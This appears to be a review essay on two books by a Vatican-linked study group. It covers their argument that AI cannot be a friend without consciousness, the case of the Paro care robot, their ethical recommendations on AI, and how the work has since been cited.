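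In discussing Harnad, the group concedes that neither behaviour nor any law that science can now detect will settle whether a seemingly personal robot is conscious. If so, nobody can show that a machine is not conscious either, which undermines the group's flat claim in the introduction that today's systems have no interior life. Elsewhere the group writes more carefully that an AI cannot be a friend "so long as" it lacks consciousness. This conditional claim is the one the group can defend, and a reader who gives current systems some small chance of having experiences could accept it without accepting that those systems cannot be friends.

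### The case of the care robot

The group's own example of a care robot, a robotic seal with large eyes called Paro, shows how far the group's argument applies. Selma Šabanović and Wan-Ling Chang, who studied elderly people's responses to Paro, found that it calmed them and helped them process their emotions, much as a therapy dog does. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many old people told it stories and secrets.

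Suppose a nursing home resident tells Paro about her late husband. The group argues that Paro is not her friend, because it is not someone who can take in what she feels. They borrow four marks of a real encounter from the Protestant theologian Karl Barth: two people look each other in the eye, speak and listen, help each other, and do so gladly. A more talkative robot could appear to do all four, but it would not feel glad. Still, the resident is calmer than she was, and the group accepts that this is worth something. They conclude that robots might supplement human care but not replace intimate relationships.

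So the argument about consciousness explains what Paro isn't, but it doesn't help the home decide whether to buy one. For that, the group turns to the philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow, who think care robots are unethical because they make people happier only by deceiving them. This seems too strong. The group itself reports research suggesting that people feel for robots even when they know how the machines work, so a resident could find Paro soothing without being fooled.

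Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, raises a more useful worry. She points out that looking after people teaches patience and empathy, and that robots meant to relieve exhausted carers may end up replacing them. A care home can act on this worry, for example by keeping its staff. In chapter 7 the group adds that families who hand over mundane tasks to save time for conversation may misunderstand charity, since small acts of service also express love. This is hard to reconcile with a supporting role for robots, because mundane tasks are the ones most people would hand over first.

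The group has a second argument against having robots as lovers or close friends, which depends much less on whether the robots are conscious. A company would design such a companion to please its buyer, who would get used to having an apparent person entirely at her disposal. The group compares this to slaveholding and quotes Frederick Douglass on how owning him turned a kind woman cruel. The objection would be stronger if the companion were conscious, because the buyer would then own someone. But the argument relies on a prediction about how a habit changes people, and the group supports it with an analogy and other scholars' opinions rather than with any study of people who live with such robots.

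### Prusak's objections

Prusak judged the book a great success as a starting point for discussion, and thought it useful partly because some of its investigations "clearly need to go deeper". He raises the philosophical problem of other minds, asking what grounds we would have for believing that other people are conscious if we denied that a robot that behaved just like a human being was. He says the authors respond by "doubling down" on the claim that AI has no subjective grasp of reality.

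The group has a better reply, which Prusak doesn't mention. Each of us knows from our own case that experience goes with a certain kind of body and behaviour. Other people share both, but a robot shares only the behaviour, so we can doubt that a robot is conscious without doubting that other people are. This doesn't show that a nervous system is necessary for consciousness, and the group says in a footnote that nobody should use biology to rule out conscious machines in advance.

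Prusak also asks for more care with the word "consciousness". His dog is aware of him but gives little sign of knowing that he is aware of it, while he and his wife are each aware of the other's awareness. The group can answer that it needs only the simplest kind of consciousness, since a being without that cannot have the more complex kinds. But friendship surely depends on the mutual awareness that Prusak and his wife have, and the group could have said more about it.

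He objects to the use of the Trinity because it brings in heavy theology and cuts short the philosophy the authors had begun. This is a fair criticism of the end of chapter 3, where the authors turn to phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, for a richer account of consciousness as always directed at something and always involved with other people. They then spend the last eight pages on grace, the sacraments and life with Christ, and hardly mention machines. The criticism is less damaging to the argument about friendship, which someone who has never heard of the Trinity could follow and accept. The authors need the theology for a larger claim, that human relationships are meant to lead to a share in God's life.

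Prusak's best suggestion is to begin with friendship. A close description of what friends do for each other might show what AI cannot provide before anyone has to say what consciousness is. The group already describes some differences that a reader can check. Against Danaher, it says that friends correct each other and try together to find out what is good for them, and that nobody will ever have to get up at night to help a sick robot to the bathroom. Prusak seems right about the order of the argument, but it would still have to address consciousness. He himself says that human friends offer "empathic self-gift", and it is hard to see what empathy could be without experience.

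The passage about God and conscious machines that Prusak found strange comes from chapter 5, where the authors explain why a robot cannot serve as a priest. His description is slightly off, since in the passage the machine would have to be conscious and God would "further" have to give it a spiritual life. The correction doesn't help the authors much, because in chapter 3 they warn against treating body and soul as two detached units, and a machine that receives a soul as an extra looks like such a pair.

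### The ethical half

Consciousness hardly matters in the second half of the book, which relies on Pope Francis's criticism of the technocratic paradigm from *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. The group adds that this attitude also diminishes the people doing the controlling, by reducing them to manipulators of material conditions. The group connects it with the idea that intelligence is just problem-solving, and traces both back to Francis Bacon, Descartes and Hobbes.

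The group contrasts this with the culture of encounter, especially encounter with disadvantaged people. The model is the Good Samaritan, who paid attention to his surroundings and responded to a concrete need. Like the later volume on education, the book treats no tool as neutral, but it doesn't conclude that technology is bad. It adds that people can use a tool in ways its designers never intended, and that much depends on who has the power to deploy it.

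Chapter 7 applies this to eight spheres of life: family, education, healthcare, politics, the military, work, culture and the environment. In each, the group compares what AI is doing with a Catholic ideal that they admit no family or hospital has ever met. Dating apps, for instance, match people by the preferences they have already shown, which leaves less room for someone unexpected. The section on the environment is more concrete and covers mining, electronic waste and the server farms that companies build on cheap rural land.

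The recommendations in chapter 8 vary in quality. One of the best is that anyone seriously affected by an AI decision should have an easy way to appeal to a human being. The group says a process would not meet this standard if it made someone wait two months and fight through endless phone menus for a benefit, because that person may give up. Agencies would also need enough staff, with enough authority, to correct mistakes. The group wants governments to give up facial recognition because of its potential for bias, and it opposes the development of lethal autonomous weapons. For ordinary work, it advises people to learn every step of a process before automating it, so that they know what they are handing over and where the AI could go wrong.

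The advice on social media is weaker. The group explains that algorithms reinforce whatever in a user makes the company money, but a page later it says that if a user brings "a desire for the things of Christ", AI will reinforce that. This may happen, but by the group's own account only if reinforcing that desire makes the company money.

### What has dated

In 2023 the group described AI systems as generally built for one application, such as playing chess, driving a car or generating text. General-purpose agents have since made this description obsolete. Scherz and Green note this change in the introduction to the group's second book, where they describe agents that receive a broad goal, choose their own strategy and use other software to book travel or schedule meetings. The first book's energy figures also come from an earlier generation of models.

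The argument about consciousness has held up much better, as the group intended. They note that people once declared chess, Go, metaphor and painting impossible for machines, and that AI systems can now do convincing versions of them all. So they chose to argue about experience instead of performance, which means that no evidence about what AI can do will count against their view or for it. The warnings about made-to-order companions matter more as the companions become more persuasive.

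### Human agency and artificial agents

The second book starts from the more everyday complaint that many people feel they have less control over their lives, even though technology companies promise that AI will let them do more. Scherz and Green agree that translation apps, text-to-speech software and scientific tools often help. But a traveller who finds her way with a map app may get stuck in a loop with an airline's chatbot, knowing that a person could fix her booking in minutes. People also lose skills or never learn them.

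In his preface, Tighe explains the book's thesis through an old distinction between freedom from interference and freedom for a purpose. Free time alone doesn't give people the second kind, because they also need a community and something worth doing. The group calls the ability to pursue what is good "freedom for excellence". AI damages it by manipulating people's choices, letting algorithms govern them, eroding their skills and speeding up their lives. Part of the remedy is subsidiarity, the principle in Catholic social teaching that families and local groups should manage what they can, with help from larger bodies when they can't.

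This thesis is easier to test than the first book's, since a researcher can check whether people who rely on an app still know their way around. But it depends on some agreement about what is good for people, and a liberal reader will ask who gets to decide. The first book partly answers this. Its authors wanted technology that makes it easier to be good, but opposed surveillance and nudging even for that purpose, because people have to choose the good themselves.

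Scherz and Green devote a chapter to whether an AI can have true agency, and the premises of the two books suggest that it cannot. Tighe's preface roots human agency in the image of God, which involves intellect, free will and stewardship. In its first book, the group had already denied that AI systems have free will, and said that a robot can help someone but cannot do so gladly. The introduction to the second book says only that an AI agent "would seem to act". If agency requires a will, a program that books flights is carrying out someone else's goal. Engineers use the word "agent" more loosely, and for some purposes their sense matters more, because a traveller whose software has bought the wrong ticket has a problem whether or not the software truly acted.

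### Who has used the work

The most important citation so far is in *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence. Footnote 98 cites pages 147 to 253 of the first book, the entire ethical half, and lists Gaudet among the editors.

The footnote shows that the drafters knew the book and thought it worth citing, but not that the group wrote any of the note or changed anyone's mind. The group's own dicastery was one of the two that issued the note, so the citation is less surprising than one from an unconnected body would be. According to Tighe's preface, the second book in turn follows *Antiqua et Nova* in contrasting intelligence as problem-solving with intelligence as an understanding of reality.

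The Portuguese translation is a sign of interest outside the Vatican, though not of how many people have read the book.

Any influence the group had on Pope Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas* is harder to establish, because the group took its main ideas from Francis and more than a century of Catholic social teaching, and Leo could draw on both without its help. The encyclical does share the group's subject, protecting the human person in the age of AI, and it came out five months after the group's second book.
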